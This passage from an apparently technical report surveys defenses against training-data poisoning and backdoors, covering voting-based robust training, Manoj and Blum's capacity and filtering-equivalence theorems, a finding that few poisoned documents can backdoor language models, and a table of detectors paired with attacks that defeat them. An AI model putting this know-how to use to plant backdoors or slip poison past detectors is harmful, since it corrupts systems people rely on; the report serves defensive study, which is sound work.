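Here g(k) is the model's average performance on samples with the feature when exactly k other such samples are in the training set. Suppose the model labels photographs with yellow squares "speed limit" 20% of the time after training on 10 others, and 26% of the time after training on 11. The strength at 10 is then 6 percentage points. The researchers measured this for a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10 by training 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their practical detector uses an approximation that needs less computation.

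Guarantees have been proved for one detector under the assumption that the attacker's feature is the strongest in the training data. The argument for this assumption is that a stronger natural feature would itself make a better backdoor, so a detector would have no reason to flag the attacker's feature first. But a clean batch also has a strongest feature, and removing the samples that contain it would discard good data.

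### Filtering and robust training

Engineers can also try to train a model that resists poisoned data without first finding it. Levine and Feizi's method splits the training data into parts, trains a model on each part and combines the models' predictions by vote. With 50 parts, nine poisoned samples can change at most nine votes, so they can't overturn an answer that leads by more than 18. The method lowers accuracy because each model is trained on little data and may never learn rare features. In a test by Lin and colleagues on CIFAR-10, it gave certified correct answers for 56% of test images with balanced classes and 15% with an imbalance ratio of 200.

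Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, examine how closely such robust training is related to filtering. Their main assumptions are that:

- there are two classes, and at least one of the models that training can choose labels every sample correctly;
- training finds a model that makes as few errors as possible on the training data;
- the attacker pastes a patch that doesn't change the true class, then gives the sample a false label;
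- the defender knows the set of patches that the attacker may use.

A backdoor then requires spare capacity in the model. Manoj and Blum define memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of unusual inputs that a type of model can label arbitrarily while still classifying ordinary data correctly. Suppose one corner pixel is black in every ordinary photograph. A linear classifier can give that pixel any weight without changing its answers on ordinary photographs, so an attacker can use a bright corner pixel as the backdoor trigger. Under these assumptions, a successful backdoor attack exists exactly when the capacity for patched images is above zero. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates these theorems and adds that a capacity of at least k allows k simultaneous attacks with different patches.

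Manoj and Blum proved that, under certain assumptions, the number of poisoned samples enough for an attack doesn't depend on the amount of clean data. This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough to attack language models, although those models don't meet the theorem's assumptions.

Manoj and Blum also prove that, under similar assumptions, filtering and robust training are nearly equivalent problems. In the running example, if the sign company can remove the 60 poisoned photographs, it can paste every possible patch onto the remaining ones, keep the true labels and train a model that ignores patches. Conversely, if it can train such a model without removing any photographs, it can use the model to find the poisoned ones, because the model will classify them as stop signs despite their false labels.

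Training with pasted patches can also show that poison is present. A stop sign with a yellow square would have the label "stop" in the company's altered copies and "speed limit" in the attacker's photographs. With enough poison, no model can fit both sets of labels, so the loss stays high.

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* calls the assumptions behind the equivalence mild, but they seem stronger than that, because an operator rarely knows which patches to expect. The result also does not cover clean-label poison, since a robust model would assign those samples the same labels they already have.

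### Naming the assumption

Every detector in this report depends on an assumption about the poison, the clean data or both. The table lists the main assumption for several methods, with a case where that assumption fails.

| Method | Main assumption | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, SPECTRE | Poison is separable in the representations | Adapted patches |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Models learn poison faster than clean data | Narcissus |
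| Frequency detector | Backdoor triggers have sharp edges | Smooth backdoor triggers |
| Deep k-NN | Most neighbours of a poisoned sample have a different label | Poison that outnumbers its clean neighbours |
| Sphere and slab rules | Harmful samples lie far from their class centre | Film reviews with thousands of irrelevant words |
| RPP | Noise changes predictions less on poison than on clean data | Small backdoor triggers in imbalanced data |

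An operator who knows these assumptions can combine detectors that rely on different ones. An attack that removes separability can defeat both spectral signatures and SPECTRE, but a label check based on DINOv2 may still catch it, because that check depends only on the labels being wrong.
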